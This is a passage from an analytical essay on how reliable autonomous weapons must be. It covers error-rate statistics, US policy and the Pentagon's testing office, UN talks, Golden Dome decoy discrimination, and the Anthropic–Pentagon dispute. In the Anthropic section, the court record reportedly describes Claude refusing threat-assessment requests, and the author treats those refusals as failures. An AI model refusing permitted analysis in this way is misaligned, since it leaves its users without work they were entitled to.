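A system that only just meets the standard will usually fail the test. If its true error rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, it has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without an error. To have a 90% chance, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 285,000.

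Combat produces far fewer trials. Patriot had two friendly-fire errors in 11 engagements in 2003, so the 95% confidence interval for its error rate runs from about 2% to 52%. Even if all 11 engagements had been correct, the 95% upper bound would have been 24%.

At one live trial a day, 30,000 trials would take 82 years. Engineers can replay recorded tracks of airliners and friendly jets much faster, so they can establish an upper limit on the software's false alarm rate fairly quickly. They have far fewer recordings of real missile attacks, so they can prove less about missed detections. Replaying data also leaves out the crew and the equipment setup, where the errors behind both airliner losses arose. The trials also have to be independent, and a thousand radar observations of one aircraft on one flight are closer to one trial than to a thousand.

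The trials also have to resemble real use, because an enemy will look for situations they left out. Suppose a system passes 30,000 trials, but 5% of the situations it meets in war were missing from the test, and it errs in 10% of those. Its overall error rate is then at least 0.5%, which is 50 times the limit the test seemed to prove.

Results from the 30,000 trials may not hold after a software update, because the trials tested the old version. With handwritten rules, engineers can sometimes show that a change affects only one part of the program and reuse the evidence for the rest. But retraining a learned model can change its output for any input. Engineers should still test the new version on the old recordings, but a good score is weaker evidence than it was the first time if they have already used those recordings to improve the model.

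Under a recent Pentagon memo on weapons against drones, officials are to treat delay as an operational risk and reuse relevant test data, according to a press release reposted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The services will not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk". Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported a corrected version in November.

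It is sensible to treat delay as a risk, because people also die at undefended bases. But it is hard to decide which changes are material. When the Army moved its Patriot batteries from short deployments to running for days, nobody would have called the clock error a new risk, because the software had not changed.

### The American rules

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It sets guidelines for reducing the probability and consequences of failures, and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or mass attacks, so a system used like Patriot or Aegis may not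 need that review. The directive requires realistic testing but sets no maximum error rate.

On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by late November. The memorandum defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones. These definitions are useful but leave open how often a system may fail. The memorandum also calls for standard test methods, which might eventually settle this.

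Critics worry that the update will weaken testing. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Democratic Senator Gallego asked what would reduce the risks if the revision shortened tests or limited commanders' judgment (Gallego, 2026). His office says he also asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous systems from attacking American troops by mistake. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a dispute over the definitions, which matter because a weapon outside the definition can avoid the review.

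The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. The unpublished revision foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that faster wars may require completely autonomous systems. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This doesn't contradict the doctrine, because the reply is about current systems and the doctrine is about future ones. But a person who monitors a machine has less chance to catch an error than one who must approve each action.

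In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would make the directive's review process a legal requirement. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. In the same draft, the committee urges the military to "maximize uses" of the technology.

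Near-miss records could be the most valuable part, because they would let researchers estimate error rates from many more events than aircraft losses alone. Researchers would also need a count of the encounters in which nothing went wrong.

### The Pentagon's test office

The draft bill relies on DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, to check that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025, Hegseth cut the office's staff from 94 to 46, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). He said an internal review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and he expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year.

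GAO audited the office in the first half of 2026 and released its report on 30 June. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) summarises its findings:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian positions | 126 | 30 ordered, with staffing back up to 45 positions by September 2025 |
| Programmes the office oversees | 265 in fiscal 2024 | 173 in fiscal 2025 |

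Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing. But by February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 active projects on a fast track to the field. GAO warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", although it did not identify a case of this.

Hegseth has described the policy as a trade: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." That can make sense for a radio or a truck, but it makes less sense for an automatic weapon, because a fault that testers miss becomes an operational risk, as it did for Patriot in 2003.

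Outsiders will also find it harder to follow weapons testing. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported in August that the Pentagon was ending its public reports on the tests. The administration's latest budget request would cut the testing office's funding by two-thirds.

### International law and the UN talks

The law of war applies to autonomous weapons as it does to all others. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Additional Protocol I requires them to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, so a crew with 30 seconds is not required to check as much as planners with a month. The law sets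 no percentage for how certain an attacker must be.

Countries have discussed specific rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The convention's latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that governments gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a significant achievement, while the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

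Seven countries had proposed immediate negotiations on binding rules. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* notes that a single country can block an agreement because the convention works by consensus.

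None of the published accounts of the talks mentions a numerical limit on errors. The closest is the Red Cross's proposal to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, but such a ban needs a test of how predictable a weapon must be, and the statement doesn't provide one.

Neither the American rules nor the law of war nor the UN talks set a maximum error rate. There is good reason not to set one for all weapons, because the ship example gave thresholds of 5% and 88% for the same missile, and a limit that suited one pattern of air traffic would be reckless or useless in another. Regulators can still use numbers for narrower purposes. In civil aviation, they expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and manufacturers have to justify that with engineering analysis, since nobody could test it directly. A military reviewer could similarly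 require each weapon to come with a claimed error rate for a particular use, the evidence for that rate, and the air traffic it assumes.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon, which was already using Anthropic's Claude models, disagreed with the AI company over how the military could use them. During negotiations over a $200 million contract, Anthropic insisted on keeping its restrictions against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. Hegseth then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which blocked it from certain military contracts. The company sued, arguing that the label was unlawful and was punishment for its views on AI safety.

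Anthropic argues that current AI models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets without human involvement. The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) reports the government's reply that private companies should not be able to constrain military action. The government also says Anthropic's restrictions could leave the military unsure how it could use Claude, or could even disable systems during an operation.

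The courts have disagreed, partly because they applied different laws. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the label in March and ruled in August that it was "illegal and baseless". In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion under a broader law, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The conservative opinion site PJ Media reports in *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) that the majority accepted the uncertainty about Claude's performance as a legitimate security concern. Lin's ruling remained in effect.

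In these accounts, neither side's argument includes an error rate. Anthropic's position is plausible, given how badly other learned models have performed on unfamiliar data. But "not reliable enough" implies that some level of reliability would be enough, and the company's case would be stronger if it specified that level and how to test for it. Its argument also concerns current models, so it does not support a permanent ban.

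The government mostly argues about who should decide, which is separate from whether the model is good enough, but part of its case concerns reliability. The appeals court's record describes Claude refusing some requests that involved threat assessments and intercepted descriptions of violence. For a commander, a model that refuses to analyse a real threat has much the same effect as one that misses it, so the Pentagon was right to count refusals as failures, and it should count wrong targets just as carefully.

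The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a Washington Post report that the military was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran during the dispute. This use doesn't show that the Pentagon trusted the model to fire by itself, since Anthropic's restriction concerned weapons without human involvement.

The June memorandum gave the Pentagon more power over its AI suppliers. It tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including the policy that no company should be able to stop the military from using an AI system it depends on. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, note that the memorandum places accountability for the military's use of AI with the chain of command rather than with outside regulators. If suppliers can't set limits, the Pentagon's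 own tests become more important, but the office that oversees them has shrunk.

### Golden Dome

Golden Dome is a planned American defence against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles, with sensors and interceptors on thousands of satellites. Two of its purposes are to defend against "decapitation", meaning an attack on a country's leaders, and rogue attacks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Cost estimates range from the White House's $185 billion to $3.6 trillion.

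The hardest identification problem in missile defence is telling warheads from decoys. A long-range missile spends most of its flight above the atmosphere, where a heavy warhead and a light balloon released together follow the same path because there is no air to slow them down. Sensors can't distinguish them by speed or position, so they have to look for differences in temperature, brightness or wobble. The attacker can hide these differences, for example by putting the warhead inside one of the balloons. Air resistance separates the light objects from the heavy ones when they re-enter the atmosphere, but by then the warhead is only a minute or so from its target.

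Suppose ten missiles each release one warhead and nine decoys. The defence correctly recognises 90% of the warheads but also mistakes 20% of the decoys for warheads:

warheads engaged = 10 × 0.9 = 9

decoys engaged = 90 × 0.2 = 18

The defence shoots at 27 objects, only nine of which are warheads, and one other warhead gets through without being fired at. With two interceptors for each object, the defence uses 54, but the existing ground-based system in Alaska and California has only 44.

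In missile defence, a mistaken shot wastes an interceptor, but a missed warhead could destroy a city, so the threshold for firing is close to zero. The defence should shoot at almost everything until it has to save interceptors for later targets. Cheap decoys therefore work even if they fool the sensors only some of the time.

Interceptors in space could hit a missile while its motor is still burning, before it releases any decoys. But the motor burns for only a few minutes, and most satellites are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment, which is presumably why the version that the Congressional Budget Office assessed needs about 7,800 of them. Gândul's *Pentagonul a finalizat cu succes primul test al sistemului „Golden Dome* reports the office's cost estimate of up to $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The office expected such a system to completely stop an attack by a regional power such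 as North Korea, but warned that a mass Russian or Chinese attack could still get through.

According to public tallies, the existing ground-based system has hit its target in a little over half of roughly 20 intercept tests since 1999. Eleven successes in 20, for instance, would give a 95% confidence interval for the hit rate of about 32% to 77%. This calculation treats different versions of the interceptor as the same weapon.

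Firing several interceptors at each warhead helps if they fail independently. If each has a 55% chance of success, four would destroy a warhead about 96% of the time, since the chance of all four failing is 0.45⁴, or about 4%. But if the sensors have mistaken a decoy for the warhead, all four interceptors can work perfectly and the warhead will still arrive.

The first Golden Dome test, in June 2026, provides little evidence about this problem. NDTV Profit's *What Is Golden Dome?* (2026) quotes Hegseth's claim that a system "flawlessly and autonomously cued, targeted, and eliminated a multitude of incoming threats". The threats were drones and cruise missiles, which don't fly through space alongside decoy balloons. Hegseth didn't say how many there were. If there were 20, destroying them all would still be consistent with missing up to 14% of similar targets. He also didn't mention any friendly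 or civilian aircraft in the test, so there is no public evidence about false alarms.

The test may still have been useful. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) quotes Lieutenant General Brian Gibson as saying that the first tests were meant to validate software and the links between sensors and weapons. Validating these is a reasonable first step, but Gibson's claim is much smaller than Hegseth's. According to NDTV Profit, the Pentagon's own plan is reportedly only for a demonstration under ideal conditions by the end of 2028.

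### When to deploy

One view is that a force should deploy a machine as soon as it makes fewer harmful errors than people do, because people also die while the force waits for near perfection, including those killed by mistake by tired or frightened people. This is a good argument when someone has compared the two at the same task and with realistic traffic, but few such comparisons exist. Testers would need about 2,300 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a human error rate of 2% and a machine error rate of 1%. A lower average error rate can also hide a new danger, because every copy of a program can make the same mistake at the same time.

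On a stricter view, a force should deploy a system only after tests have shown that its error rate is below a stated limit. This protects people from optimistic sales claims. But tests may not be able to show this for rare events, and a ship without an approved defence can still be sunk. A force could meet the standard more easily by restricting the system's use, for example to a closed area of sea where no airliners fly, and testing it only for that use.

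The third position is to rule out some uses whatever the error rate. The Red Cross and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots want to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and several governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The UN human rights office doubts that machines can make the complex assessments the law requires, and asks who would be accountable for their mistakes. Opponents of a ban can reply that if a machine did kill fewer civilians, banning it would lead to more deaths.

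That reply depends on being able to measure the machine's errors. People can usually establish afterwards what a missile-defence weapon hit, but when a weapon picks out individual fighters among civilians, they often can't tell whether the person it hit was a fighter. The dispute over Lavender's 10% figure is partly about who counted as a fighter, and a strike can destroy the evidence. In such cases nobody can show that the machine is better than people or that it meets any limit on errors, so the case for a ban is strongest there.
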